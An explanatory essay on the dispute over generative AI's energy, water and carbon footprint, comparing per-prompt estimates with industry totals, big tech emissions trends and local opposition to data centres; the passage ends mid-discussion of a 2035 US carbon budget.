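# Is everyday AI use an environmental disaster? The arguments over AI's new demand for energy and water

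## What the dispute is about and how using AI consumes energy and water

Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is software that produces text, images or video on request. It runs in data centres, which are buildings full of computers that use electricity day and night. Many evaporate water to stay cool. Since about 2023, people have argued over whether using generative AI does serious environmental harm. Some say the harm from one person's use is trivial compared with that from driving, heating a home or eating meat. Others say AI is a new and fast-growing source of demand that keeps fossil fuel plants running and strains the places that host data centres.

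In everyday life the argument tends to be short and rude. Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, describes mentioning the chatbot at parties and hearing from strangers that it is terrible for the planet. Online, according to Transformer's *We’re getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong*, anyone who admits to an AI-written email can expect the reply that nobody needed that acre of rainforest anyway. The usual comeback is that a burger is worse. Bontigui and Patel (2026), in *From Tokens to Burgers*, worked this out for Colossus 2, a Memphis data centre belonging to Elon Musk's AI company xAI. They put the water behind one cheeseburger, mostly irrigation for cattle feed, at 245 gallons, and concluded that the same water would cover 30 prompts a day for 668 years. That is about an eighth of a millilitre per prompt. (Another figure in the same essay,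 for text produced per gallon, gives nearer 530 years, which hardly matters to the point.)

Critics of the burger comparison think it measures AI's footprint too narrowly. In *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion*, Kolasi points out that researchers include the water used to grow feed crops when they calculate beef's footprint, and wants AI judged in the same way, as an industry rather than by a single answer. Bontigui and Patel partly meet this objection on water because they count the water used to make the chips, but whether a single prompt is the right unit of comparison remains open.

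Americans are more concerned about AI's environmental impact than about that of meat, the reverse of the ranking in the burger reply. A poll by EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, and AP-NORC, a polling centre (2025), found that 41% were very or extremely concerned about AI's impact, against 29% for meat production and 23% for air travel.

### What happens when someone sends a prompt

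From here on, a prompt means one request to an AI system together with the answer. The request travels to a data centre, where a trained model is ready to run on specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). Running the model to produce an answer is called inference. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that one answer takes roughly 100 trillion calculations.

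The chips turn the electricity they use into heat, which the building has to remove. In newer data centres, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the server racks, picks up the heat and passes it to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors. The amount of water used on site depends largely on the design of that last step. Bontigui and Patel distinguish dry cooling, a closed loop that uses very little water after the first fill, from wet cooling, which works by evaporation. Adiabatic cooling lies between the two, spraying a mist to cool the incoming air in hot weather. Dry systems use more electricity than wet ones, so saving water on site often increases electricity use.

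Data centres use electricity for cooling, networking and lighting as well as for the chips. Ostrovsky writes that less than half the power in an AI data centre reaches the chips. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, puts the GPUs' share at 50% to 60% in the largest operators' buildings. By either estimate, a test that measures only the chips misses roughly half the electricity.

That electricity comes from the grid or from generators on the site. Burning gas or coal for it emits carbon dioxide, and many power stations also evaporate water to cool the steam they make. Colossus 2 is an exception because its gas turbines have no steam stage, so they emit carbon dioxide but consume no water. It is harder to decide how much of a grid's pollution to attribute to one new user, and the answer depends on whether one counts an average share or only the extra emissions that the new demand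 causes.

Training, the long computation that builds a model, also uses energy before anyone types a prompt. *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023) gives an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for training GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT. Ritchie cites a report of 310,000 megawatt-hours for xAI's Grok 4, about 240 times as much. Ostrovsky shows that the final training run takes less than a quarter of research and development computing at the three companies for which Epoch AI has estimates. Experiments and abandoned models make up the rest.

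The other is embodied emissions, which come from making the chips, servers and buildings. Google's emissions have risen 51% since 2019, and Newswav's *Using Google's AI prompt akin to five drops of water* attributes this largely to manufacturing and assembling AI hardware.

To assign a prompt its share of these impacts, an analyst has to divide them by all the work the model and the hardware will ever do, a total that companies do not publish. Masley starts from 0.3 watt-hours for the answer alone. Adding training, chip manufacture and the somewhat dirtier power that data centres buy, he arrives at 0.28 grams of CO2, which he equates with using about 0.8 watt-hours. On that estimate, these additions more than double the carbon emissions of a prompt, but the total is still tiny.

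A watt measures how fast something uses energy, and a watt-hour (Wh) measures how much it has used. A 10-watt bulb uses one watt-hour in six minutes. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is a thousand watt-hours, and an average American household uses about 29 kWh a day. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kWh. The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 analysis by the International Energy Agency (IEA), the intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand. Engineers rate power plants and large data centres in gigawatts, and a data centre drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh.

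Greenhouse gas emissions are measured in grams or tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. Carbon intensity, the grams emitted per kWh, converts energy use into emissions. Masley's figure of 0.28 grams for 0.8 Wh works out to 350 grams per kWh.

### Four claims under one complaint

Someone who says that using AI is wrecking the planet may be making any of four claims, and people slide between them without noticing.

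1. The per-prompt claim: one prompt does notable harm.
2. The total claim: all AI use together accounts for a large share of environmental damage.
3. The growth claim: AI's expansion is a distinct harm because the demand is new.
4. The blame claim: a person does wrong by using AI.

A text prompt can use very little energy while AI's total use is large and rising, because the total also includes many other uses. Ritchie, who is head of research at Our World in Data, illustrates this with a rough calculation. If the world sent 10 billion text prompts a day, about as many as there are Google searches, and each used a generous 1 Wh, they would use 3.65 TWh a year. That is about 2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. The rest goes to some mixture of training, video, AI built into search and advertising, and business use, in proportions that the companies do not disclose.

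Gilbert (2025), in *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?*, accepts part of the complaint and rejects the rest. He rejects the claim that each prompt uses a lot of energy. Even on an old, high estimate, running an electric oven for an hour uses as much energy as 1,379 messages. He also rejects blaming users, and sees little sense in discouraging people from using chatbots on environmental grounds when they could insulate their homes. He notes that AI accounts for only 14% of data centre energy use. But he thinks competition between developers makes training wasteful, and he worries about the places where data centres cluster. In 2022 their demand led the Greater London Authority to warn housebuilders that three west London boroughs would have no new grid connections for 13 years. That case concerns data centres in general and predates the chatbot boom, so it is evidence that concentrated demand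 can strain a local grid, but not that AI has done so.

More often, people answer one claim with evidence about another. Masley argued that a prompt costs a user a small fraction of a cent in electricity. Belshaw replied in part that data centres had absorbed all of Ireland's additional wind generation between 2017 and 2023. Both can be true, since Masley was describing a single prompt and Belshaw the growth in data centres' electricity use. Masley's later post, *A few meta points on my posts on AI and the environment* (2025), proposed comparing personal use with one's whole footprint, and AI's global and local impact with that of other industries, which would prevent some of these mismatches.

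The word "disaster" is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI causes a large share of the world's environmental damage. The IEA expects emissions from all data centres, AI or not, to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, roughly 2% of the global electricity sector's emissions. "Disaster" could instead mean that AI's impact is growing fast when emissions need to fall. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for data centres as a whole.

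"Environmental disaster" might also mean severe damage in particular places. Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's, according to Ritchie. Ostrovsky reports that University of Tennessee researchers found a spike in nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate lung disease, in neighbourhoods near xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis after the company installed gas turbines there. Evidence for one meaning does little to support the others. Pollution near the turbines can harm families even with a 2% share of the world's electricity emissions, so it does not show that the global share is large.

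### From ten Google searches to local moratoriums

For about two years, the dispute centered on one statistic, that a ChatGPT prompt uses ten times the electricity of a Google search. The search figure dates from 2009. That year the physicist Alex Wissner-Gross estimated that a typical search produced 7 grams of CO2. Google replied in a post, *Powering a Google search*, Google (2009), and eWeek's *Green-minded Google Gets Red-faced Over Search Energy Consumption Claims* reported the company's figure of 0.0003 kWh (0.3 Wh) per search, including preparatory work such as building the search index.

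The "ten times" figure came from a remark about money. In February 2023, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would likely cost ten times as much as a keyword search. The Inquirer ran the story, which was about computing bills, as *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023).

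In October that year de Vries, a researcher in Amsterdam who studies the footprint of digital technology, multiplied Google's 0.3 Wh by ten and got about 3 Wh. He checked this against an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT ran on 3,617 servers, used 564 megawatt-hours a day and answered 195 million requests a day, which is 2.9 Wh per request. De Vries wrote "at most" because the 564 megawatt-hours assumes that the servers run at their full 6.5 kilowatts for 24 hours. The comparison was also uneven because Google's figure included indexing done in advance, while the ChatGPT figure left out training.

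De Vries had warned against both optimistic and pessimistic extremes, but others repeated the number without the warning or the words "at most". By January 2024, according to S&P Global, the IEA had used it in an electricity report to project that 9 billion AI searches a day would need almost 10 TWh a year. That June, The Star's *Power grab* (2024) credited the number to the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body. AFP's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025) credited it to the IEA. The World Economic Forum's video *How much energy is needed to power your ChatGPT conversation?* gave the tenfold comparison "according to ChatGPT itself".

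Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy* examined a more extreme claim, made in a LinkedIn post, that using ChatGPT ten times a day for a year emits as much CO2 as a flight from New York to Paris. Even at 2.9 Wh per use, a year of this would take less than 11 kWh, which an average American household uses in about nine hours.

The rebuttals came in 2025. In February, *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that a typical prompt uses about 0.3 Wh, a tenth of the earlier figure. The estimate was lower mainly because SemiAnalysis had assumed much longer answers than chatbots typically give, but also because Epoch AI assumed newer chips and a somewhat smaller model. OpenAI's chief executive and Google gave similar figures later that year. Ritchie, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that many climate-conscious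 people felt guilty about using ChatGPT and judged others for it, and that the data had persuaded her to stop worrying. According to the IEA's 2026 analysis, doing all the world's internet searches as simple AI prompts would use less than 4 TWh a year. However, video generation and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text prompt.

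Gilbert notes that it is unclear whether a Google search still uses 0.3 Wh, because the only source is that post from 2009. So although the numerator of the ratio that started the argument is now better measured, its denominator is unknown.

In 2026 the dispute shifted towards the building of data centres. Gallup first asked Americans about them that March, and its *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed having one nearby, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. In a follow-up survey, half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centres use. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned bills and other costs, so not all of the opposition is environmental. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in four months.

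Many places followed public opinion with moratoriums on data centers. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Otchere, 2026) reports that New York had passed a statewide moratorium by July. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) cites a count of more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states by early November. Local governments passed 73 of them in June and 28 in September, so the pace may have peaked, though the count was still incomplete. The most common length is a year, and councils often say they need the time to write rules on zoning, water and energy.

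## The case that everyday AI use is negligible

The best-known defence of everyday AI use comes from Andy Masley, a blogger who taught physics for seven years. Hannah Ritchie checked his assumptions in 2025 and agreed with him. Matthew Roling, who runs a climate programme at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, reached a similar conclusion about individual users in Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI?* (2025). He looked into the question because people kept asking how "the climate person" could use AI.

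The case has four premises. A prompt uses very little energy and water. Its use should be compared with a person's whole footprint, not with a Google search. If something is a tiny share of each user's footprint, it stays a tiny share when everyone does it. And because people give climate change so little attention, that attention should go to heating, transport, food and the power supply.

### A year of prompts

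Masley calculates that a prompt's 0.28 grams of CO2 is about 1/150,000 of what the average American emits in a day. Driving a car four feet emits as much as a prompt. If he ran ChatGPT's servers at home in Washington, DC, he would have to send 19,600 prompts to add a dollar to his electricity bill.

Suppose someone sends 30 text prompts a day, each using 0.24 Wh, Google's own figure for the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot. That makes 7.2 Wh a day, or about 2.6 kWh a year. At 370 grams of CO2 per kWh, roughly the US average, generating that electricity emits just under a kilogram of CO2 a year.

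Roling puts emissions from a cross-country American flight at more than a quarter of a ton per passenger, and from a hamburger at 2 to 3 kilograms. The table's figures for driving and diet are twelve times the approximate monthly figures for a typical British adult in *The Moral Panic Over AI's Carbon Footprint* (2026), a personal blog post. Masley estimates in *For the climate, little things don't add up* that going vegan for a year saves 0.4 tonnes.

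| Activity | CO2 | Years of light AI use that emit as much |
|---|---|---|
| 30 text prompts a day for a year | about 1 kg | 1 |
| One hamburger (Kellogg Insight) | 2–3 kg | 2–3 |
| One US cross-country flight (Kellogg Insight) | over 250 kg | over 250 |
| Going vegan for a year, saving (Masley) | 400 kg | 400 |
| A year's meat, UK adult (*The Moral Panic Over AI's Carbon Footprint*) | 1,100–1,300 kg | 1,100–1,300 |
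| A year's driving, UK adult (*The Moral Panic Over AI's Carbon Footprint*) | 1,200–1,400 kg | 1,200–1,400 |

The two diet figures differ by about a factor of three, and neither is precise. Roling's figure for driving is probably too high. He allows up to five tons a year for a 20-mile round-trip commute, but a petrol car emitting about 400 grams a mile would produce about 2 tonnes over 250 working days. These problems matter little because the AI side of the comparison is one kilogram.

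The kilogram figure is less certain than it looks, because published estimates of a prompt's carbon footprint differ by more than a hundredfold. Google's is 0.03 grams, which is low partly because Google counts the clean power it has contracted to buy. Masley's 0.28 grams includes training and hardware. Ritchie used 3 grams in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, before better estimates appeared, and Roling uses 5. The person sending 30 prompts a day would emit about 0.3, 3, 33 or 55 kilograms a year. Even the highest is less than a quarter of the flight's emissions, so the first premise holds under all four estimates.

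Some of the comparisons people use to defend AI are weaker. Roling says that eating two fewer hamburgers a year would cover his AI use. At his own figure of 5 grams a query, that would offset 800 to 1,200 queries a year, or two or three a day, which is enough for an occasional user but not for someone who sends 30. Streaming is also a poor comparison. Roling says that an hour of video emits about 300 times as much as a query, which would make a query equal to 12 seconds of streaming. Masley thinks a prompt uses as much data centre energy as ten to twenty minutes of Netflix. Roling's figure implies that streaming emits 1.5 kilograms an hour, which resembles a widely reported 2019 claim that half an hour of Netflix emitted as much as driving four miles. According to Transformer, the IEA found that claim too high by a factor of about 90.

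### Why "ten times a Google search" shows so little

Masley's best example compares a digital clock, which draws about one watt, with an analogue watch, which draws about one microwatt. Someone who replaces the watch with the clock uses a million times as much electricity to tell the time, but still uses very little. Calling the clock a million times worse for the climate would be true, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to buy one.

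A one-watt clock uses 24 Wh a day, as much as 100 prompts at Google's figure. The light user's 30 prompts use less than a third of that.

The example shows only that a ratio between two activities cannot tell us whether the larger one is large. That refutes the argument from search engines, but whether a prompt is small still depends on the measurements. Masley makes the same point with money. If the price of a monthly gum ball rises from one cent to ten, someone trying to save should still look at their weekly $50 restaurant meal.

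Instead of using the ratio, Masley asks how many prompts would raise a person's footprint by 1%. His cheat sheet gives about 1,000. In Bateman and Masley's *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (2026), an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, he gave a range of 200 to 1,000. On that range, 30 prompts a day add between 0.03% and 0.15%. Even the higher percentage, five times what the cheat sheet implies, is far less than almost everything else in a household adds.

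Masley built a calculator because readers told him they could not trust his numbers. He explains in *A plug for a tool I made* that its figures come from EcoLogits, a group that is much more critical of AI's environmental impact than he is and that includes the manufacture of the hardware. The calculator still shows that most chatbots add little to a person's emissions.

### From one user to everyone

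Masley answers the usual objection, that small things add up, by arguing that they add up in tonnes but not as a share of total emissions. Suppose prompts make up the same fraction *s* of each person's footprint, and the footprints are *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on. Everyone's prompts together emit *s* × (*F*₁ + *F*₂ + …), which is still a fraction *s* of everyone's emissions. If everyone on Earth stopped the microwave a second early, they would save a lot of electricity but make no noticeable difference to climate change.

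The algebra is right, but it applies only to prompts, which by Ritchie's rough calculation use about 2% of AI data centres' electricity. Masley's own figures also imply a small share. At 0.28 grams each, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day emit about 0.26 million tonnes a year, roughly 1% of the 30 million tonnes he attributes to all AI in 2024. Those 30 million tonnes were 0.07% of the world's emissions.

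Masley misplaces a decimal point when he writes that 100 prompts a day would add about 0.007% to a person's emissions. The same post gives the emissions from 100 prompts as 28 grams, which is about 0.07% of an American's daily total. The error makes AI's share of global emissions look ten times higher than the individual share, a gap he explains by saying that people use a lot of AI without realising it and that Americans have unusually large footprints. With the corrected figure the two shares match, but only by coincidence, since Ritchie expects that very few people send 100 prompts a day.

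A better way to close the gap, which Masley also tries, is to assign each user an equal share of all the electricity AI uses. He guesses that American AI data centres used about 48 TWh in 2024 and served 500 million people, or 96 kWh each. That is about 37 times what the light user's prompts need. At 370 grams of CO2 per kWh, it comes to some 36 kilograms a year, about a seventh of a cross-country flight. The inputs are guesses, and AI's electricity use has grown quickly since. Even so, this is a stronger defence of the individual than the figure for a single prompt, because it counts all the electricity.

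### Competition for attention

Masley's last premise is about what campaigners should ask of people. He argues that if someone hears only one message about the climate this year, it should not be about chatbots. He cites surveys in which only 23% of Americans say they have thought a lot about climate change and 65% say they rarely or never discuss it with friends.

He compares three imaginary people. Kate joins a committee of 500 that works for a year to keep a nuclear power plant open for another ten. Bob goes vegan for a year. Freddy, who had been sending ChatGPT 2,000 prompts a day, quits for a year. Kate's share of the avoided emissions is 70,000 tonnes, while Bob saves 0.4 tonnes and Freddy 0.2. The figure for Kate assumes that the plant would have closed without the committee and that fossil fuels would have replaced it. Even if her share were a hundred times smaller, it would still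 be far larger than Bob's or Freddy's savings.

Ritchie also wants people to focus on what she sees as the big things: diet, cars, home heating and flights. She reproduces a chart in which asking ChatGPT 50,000 fewer questions, about 14 years' worth at ten a day, saves less carbon than recycling or changing light bulbs. The chart used the old estimate of 3 Wh per prompt, so the real saving is probably even smaller.

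Masley adds that giving up AI may raise someone's emissions, depending on what they do with the time they save. Reading the answers to 1,000 prompts takes about six and a half hours. A person who spent those hours driving would emit far more, though a person who spent them reading a library book would not.

There is little evidence that concern about AI crowds out other climate action. The surveys show that people seldom think about climate change, but not that a warning about AI makes anyone less likely to insulate a house or vote for a wind farm. The poll in which more Americans worried about AI's environmental impact than about that of meat or air travel suggests that many people rank the harms wrongly, but nobody knows what they would have worried about otherwise. Defenders of AI sometimes also accuse its critics of hypocrisy, but the crowding-out argument doesn't depend on that charge.

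### Two views of data centres

Masley, Ritchie and Roling agree that an individual's AI use is negligible, but they disagree about data centers. In her article, Ritchie says she thinks AI's total energy demand is a problem, of similar size to other sectors that need electrifying, such as cars and heating. She repeated this after Google published its much lower figure, in her newsletter post *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (Sustainability by Numbers, 2025), and added that growing demand will be a challenge, particularly locally.

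Roling is more worried. He says the large technology companies used to lead on emissions targets, but many are now retreating from them because they are racing to build and will take whatever electricity is cheap and available, often from gas or coal. He wants regulators to set standards for efficiency, water use and siting, and companies to disclose what they consume. He also says businesses that buy AI can move their spending to the supplier with the cleanest power. Kellogg Insight quotes him on a video-game producer who chose a cloud provider partly for that reason.

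In Bateman and Masley's *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (2026), the full podcast behind the Carnegie interview, Masley recalls assuming in early 2025 that data centres were probably as damaging as people said. Around that April or May, he began reading the coverage closely and decided that much of it relied on huge numbers without context. In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, he still describes AI beyond chatbots as bad for local environments, and future AI as a coming problem. He now argues that data centres are among the most efficient ways to use electricity, and that people fear them mainly because they are visible.

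To explain this he imagines a single national microwave to which Americans teleport their dinners. It would use about 25 gigawatt-hours a day, as much as Seattle. People would demand that it be shut down and go back to ovens, which would emit roughly ten times as much. Americans already use that much electricity for microwaving, spread across millions of kitchens. The largest data centres are efficient in the same way. For every kWh their computers use, they use about 0.1 kWh for cooling and other overheads, against an industry average of 0.56.

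The analogy is a good reply to anyone who objects to a data centre only because it is big, but it is a weaker guide to how much electricity AI uses. All of America's microwaves use about 9 TWh a year, while by Masley's figure the country's AI used about 40 TWh in 2023. A real national microwave would also strain the grid around it. Masley accepts that data centres do this, and that utilities have delayed closing fossil fuel plants as a result. He proposes local regulation and a cleaner grid, much as Roling does. They differ more on how alarming the total is, and Masley thinks AI belongs near the bottom of any list of industries to cut.

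*Data centers are more easier on the environment than you might think*, a letter published by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, goes further and argues that blocking data centres would do the environment more harm than good. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

### What the argument depends on

The case depends first on typical use, which means text and perhaps images. Ritchie excludes people who make a lot of video. She cites MIT Technology Review's estimate of nearly 1 kWh for a five-second clip. She is somewhat sceptical of it, but if it is right, making three clips uses more electricity than the light user's prompts do in a year.

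Long answers use more energy, but the time needed to read them limits how many a person can use. Masley guesses that a "deep research" request, for which a chatbot searches the web and writes a long report, uses 30 Wh, about a hundred times as much as an ordinary prompt. It would take 14 a day to raise an American's emissions by 1%, and reading that many reports would fill a working day. Agent tasks remove this limit, because a model can work for hours on text that nobody will read. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, cites an estimate by Arthur Clune that developers who spend $100 a day on AI could cause emissions over a year equal to those of one short-haul flight.

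The argument also depends on the assumption that emissions from a growing industry do no more harm than the same emissions from an established one. Masley defends this by arguing that every industry's emissions are new each day. But the yearly total calculates each prompt's emissions from the grid's average carbon intensity and ignores any effect the prompt has on what companies build next. A reader raised this objection in a comment on Ritchie's article, comparing AI with fast fashion, where each purchase is small but together they encourage companies to make more.

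## The case that AI's growth is a distinct environmental harm

Critics of the per-prompt defence see the comparison with fast fashion as central to their case. The climate and energy analyst Ketan Joshi published *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact* in August 2025, the same week Google released its figure for Gemini. He accepted that one chatbot query uses less energy than heating food or driving. But he argued that a share of someone's daily footprint is the wrong measure for a service whose energy use is growing so fast, since even an SUV can look acceptable when compared with a large enough total.

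Other critics share parts of his argument. He argues that companies choose which per-prompt figure to publish, and that this figure hides the total. He says a lot of AI output appears without anyone asking for it, and when people do ask, AI often replaces a tool that uses much less energy, or no tool at all. Because emissions have to fall, he argues, any large new demand for energy uses up part of a shrinking emissions allowance.

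Joshi also thinks Masley is attacking a position that climate groups don't hold. He found no organisation or prominent environmentalist telling people off for using ChatGPT, though he admits that plenty of people on the social network Bluesky do. If he is right, campaigners are wasting little effort on the issue, which weakens Masley's point about competition for attention. Replying in a comment under the article, Masley strongly disagreed that asking whether individual prompts are bad puts too much focus on individuals.

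### A figure the companies chose

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, without saying how he knew. The French developer Mistral published a more detailed account some weeks later, and Google's paper followed. Joshi doesn't think the timing was a coincidence. A per-query figure suits a company because it can fall even while the company's total energy use rises.

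Google's paper has "at Google Scale" in its title, but it reports the energy used by the median text prompt. Unlike a mean, the median barely reflects how much energy the heaviest requests use. The figure also excludes images and video, although Google promotes its video generator. Joshi wanted Google to publish the mean, the range and, above all, the total. He compares the per-query figure to the "carbon footprint", an idea that fossil fuel companies popularised and that shifted responsibility to their customers. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, pointed to Masley's post when pressed for more information about its energy use.

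Google's per-prompt figure seems about right, since Epoch AI had arrived at 0.3 Wh six months before Google's paper. But Ritchie estimates that text prompts account for only 2% of the industry's energy use, which tends to support Joshi on the total, because a per-prompt figure leaves out nearly all of it.

### Answers nobody asked for

Joshi is "willing to bet" that a big share of text generation, perhaps most of it, happens without clear human intent. His main example is Google Search, which now puts an AI-written paragraph above the results whether or not the user wants one. He also cites research on how software steers people towards AI with prominent buttons, pop-up banners and features that are hard to turn off. He thinks companies do this because they can't recover their investment unless use keeps growing, and compares them to a water supplier that installs thousands of open taps to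 raise its delivery figures.

Doug Belshaw, who co-wrote a paper on AI for the campaign group Friends of the Earth, makes a similar complaint in *Oh I'm using more energy*. He says companies are "shoving AI into everything" and almost forcing people to use it.

Joshi's bet is unproven, and search summaries probably use little energy, since the IEA estimates that answering all the world's searches with simple AI prompts would take under 1% of the energy data centres use. Still, unrequested output weakens one part of the defence, because the limit that reading time sets on a person's AI use doesn't apply to text nobody wanted to read. It is also hard to blame users for output they didn't request.

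### The calculator and the chatbot

Joshi says that generative AI either creates completely new demand or replaces something far more efficient. He has seen people use it to make square tiles with plain text on them, a job for a text box in PowerPoint. Doing a sum with a chatbot, he says, takes several million times as much energy as a calculator and is much more likely to give a wrong answer. (Chatbots have become far better at arithmetic since he wrote that, though not lighter than a calculator.)

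The calculator ratio has the same weakness as Masley's clock and watch. The point about new demand is stronger. An electric car or a heat pump also adds to electricity use, but it replaces petrol or gas, whereas a novelty video replaces nothing. Some AI use does save energy elsewhere, for instance by shortening the time someone spends at a computer. The effect on the climate depends on net-new demand, which is the energy AI uses minus the energy it saves elsewhere, and neither side has a good figure for that.

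### Company emissions and company targets

Company totals can grow even if each use of AI has a small impact, because enough small impacts add up to a large one. So Joshi is wrong to argue that the totals ought to be shrinking if AI's impact were as small as the per-prompt figures suggest. But the totals are the right figures to examine, and they have moved sharply away from the companies' targets. Clancy (2026) compares the latest emissions reports from the four big cloud and AI companies in *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset*. The reports cover 2025, except Microsoft's, which covers its financial year to June 2025.

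| Company | Electricity use, one year | Emissions, one year | Emissions since baseline | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | +37% | +18% | over 80% above 2019 | Net zero by 2030 |
| Microsoft | +24% | +25% | about 58% above 2020 | Carbon negative by 2030 |
| Amazon | – | +16% | 58% above 2019 | Net zero by 2040 |
| Meta | +35% | +45% | indirect emissions more than double 2021 | Net zero in 2030, under review |

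The baseline comparisons for Google and Amazon come from Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* (2026) and *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge* (2026). The comparison for Microsoft comes from The Next Web's *Microsoft promised to be carbon negative. Its emissions just jumped 25%* (2026), and its electricity figure is from Quartz (2026).

The emissions figures use market-based accounting, which credits a company with the clean power it has contracted to buy. Location-based accounting uses the actual mix of power on the local grid. Meta's emissions were 11.9 million tonnes by the market-based method and 21.7 million by the location-based one. Google's rose 18% and 29% respectively, according to *Data Center Owners Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead*, an investigation by the commercial property news outlet Bisnow.

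Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) attributes most of the increase in Google's emissions to the manufacture of chips, servers and other AI hardware. Brandt (2026), Google's chief sustainability officer, reports in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that the company's supply chain emissions rose 25%, while emissions from its own operations fell 2% thanks to clean power purchases. Brandt also concedes that Google's AI infrastructure is growing faster than the grid is getting cleaner.

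The 25% rise in Microsoft's emissions overstates the physical change. Microsoft explains in its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) that it stopped using a kind of renewable energy certificate that lets a buyer claim clean power without adding any to the grid. Emissions from purchased electricity rose from about 0.3 million tonnes (nearly 2% of a 16.2 million total) to 2.6 million (13% of 20.3 million), which accounts for more than half of the whole increase. Electricity use grew by only a quarter, so most of that jump must come from the accounting change. Location-based emissions, which certificates don't affect, rose 15%. However, certificates that Microsoft now describes as "non-additional" also made its earlier figures, which defenders could quote as progress, look better.

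Amazon (2026) reports that its carbon footprint rose from 69.55 to 80.85 million tonnes, and its emissions per dollar of revenue rose as well. *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the company's sustainability chief expects data centre building to keep pushing the footprint up for years.

Meta is the only one of the four to say publicly that it may change its timetable. It had pledged that by the end of 2031 its indirect emissions, such as those from suppliers and construction, would be no higher than in 2021. They are now more than 105% above their 2021 level. *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026) reports that the 45% increase doesn't yet reflect the full impact of some of the biggest gas projects planned for Meta's data centres.

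The companies' targets were for lower total emissions, not slower growth in emissions, and the critics are right that the companies are moving away from them. A defender can say that a missed target shows only that a company grew faster than it planned, not that its emissions are large by world standards. Microsoft made roughly this argument a year earlier in *Our 2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025), which described a 23.4% rise in emissions since 2020 as modest beside a 168% rise in energy use.

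### How much of the rise is AI

None of these totals shows AI's share separately. Amazon's includes its parcel business, and TTNews' *Amazon emissions rose 16% in 2025* (2026) lists delivery fuel and more package deliveries among the causes of the increase, alongside data centre construction and purchased electricity. Bisnow's count of 171 million tonnes for six of the largest companies has the same problem, since Amazon accounts for nearly half of it.

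The companies' explanations vary. Amazon attributed its higher energy demand in 2024 to AI chips, according to Engadget's *Amazon's AI push is undermining its sustainability goals* (2025). Microsoft blamed "AI and cloud expansion." In its report for 2024, quoted in Bioterra's *Google's data center energy use grew 27% in one year* (2025), Google attributed its growing demand to Cloud, Search and YouTube as well as AI.

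Joshi points out that Google's rate of growth doubled between 2023 and 2024, and asks what else but generative AI could explain it. A rough calculation suggests that AI could explain about half of the 2025 increase. Google used around 3.5 times as much electricity in 2025 as in 2019, and its use grew 27% in 2024 and 37% in 2025. That puts 2023 at about twice the 2019 level, or growth of some 19% a year before the boom reached full speed. If that rate had continued, it would have produced the other half of the 2025 increase. The estimate is crude because Google was already running a lot of AI in 2019, and the old trend might have slowed.

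Industry-wide figures suggest a larger share. In 2025, electricity use grew by 50% at AI-focused data centres, adding roughly 52 TWh, and by 17% across all data centres, adding about 70 TWh. AI-focused sites therefore accounted for nearly three quarters of the growth. Generative AI's share is smaller by an unknown amount, because these sites also do other work, such as choosing advertisements.

### A shrinking allowance

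People often tell Joshi that data centres don't matter because their share of world energy use is in single digits. He says that when he asks what percentage would matter, he never gets an answer. The Center for Biological Diversity, an American conservation group, sets a standard by comparing data centres' emissions with what a climate target would still allow, instead of with today's total.

*Data Crunch* (Fleming and Su, 2025) did this for the United States in 2035. Fleming and Su began with the Biden administration's December 2024 pledge to cut emissions to 61–66% below the 2005 level by 2035. Meeting the easier end of that range would limit the whole economy to 3,434 million tonnes, about 45% less than in 2024. They assumed the power sector would cut its emissions by the same proportion, from 1,450 million tonnes to 804 million.

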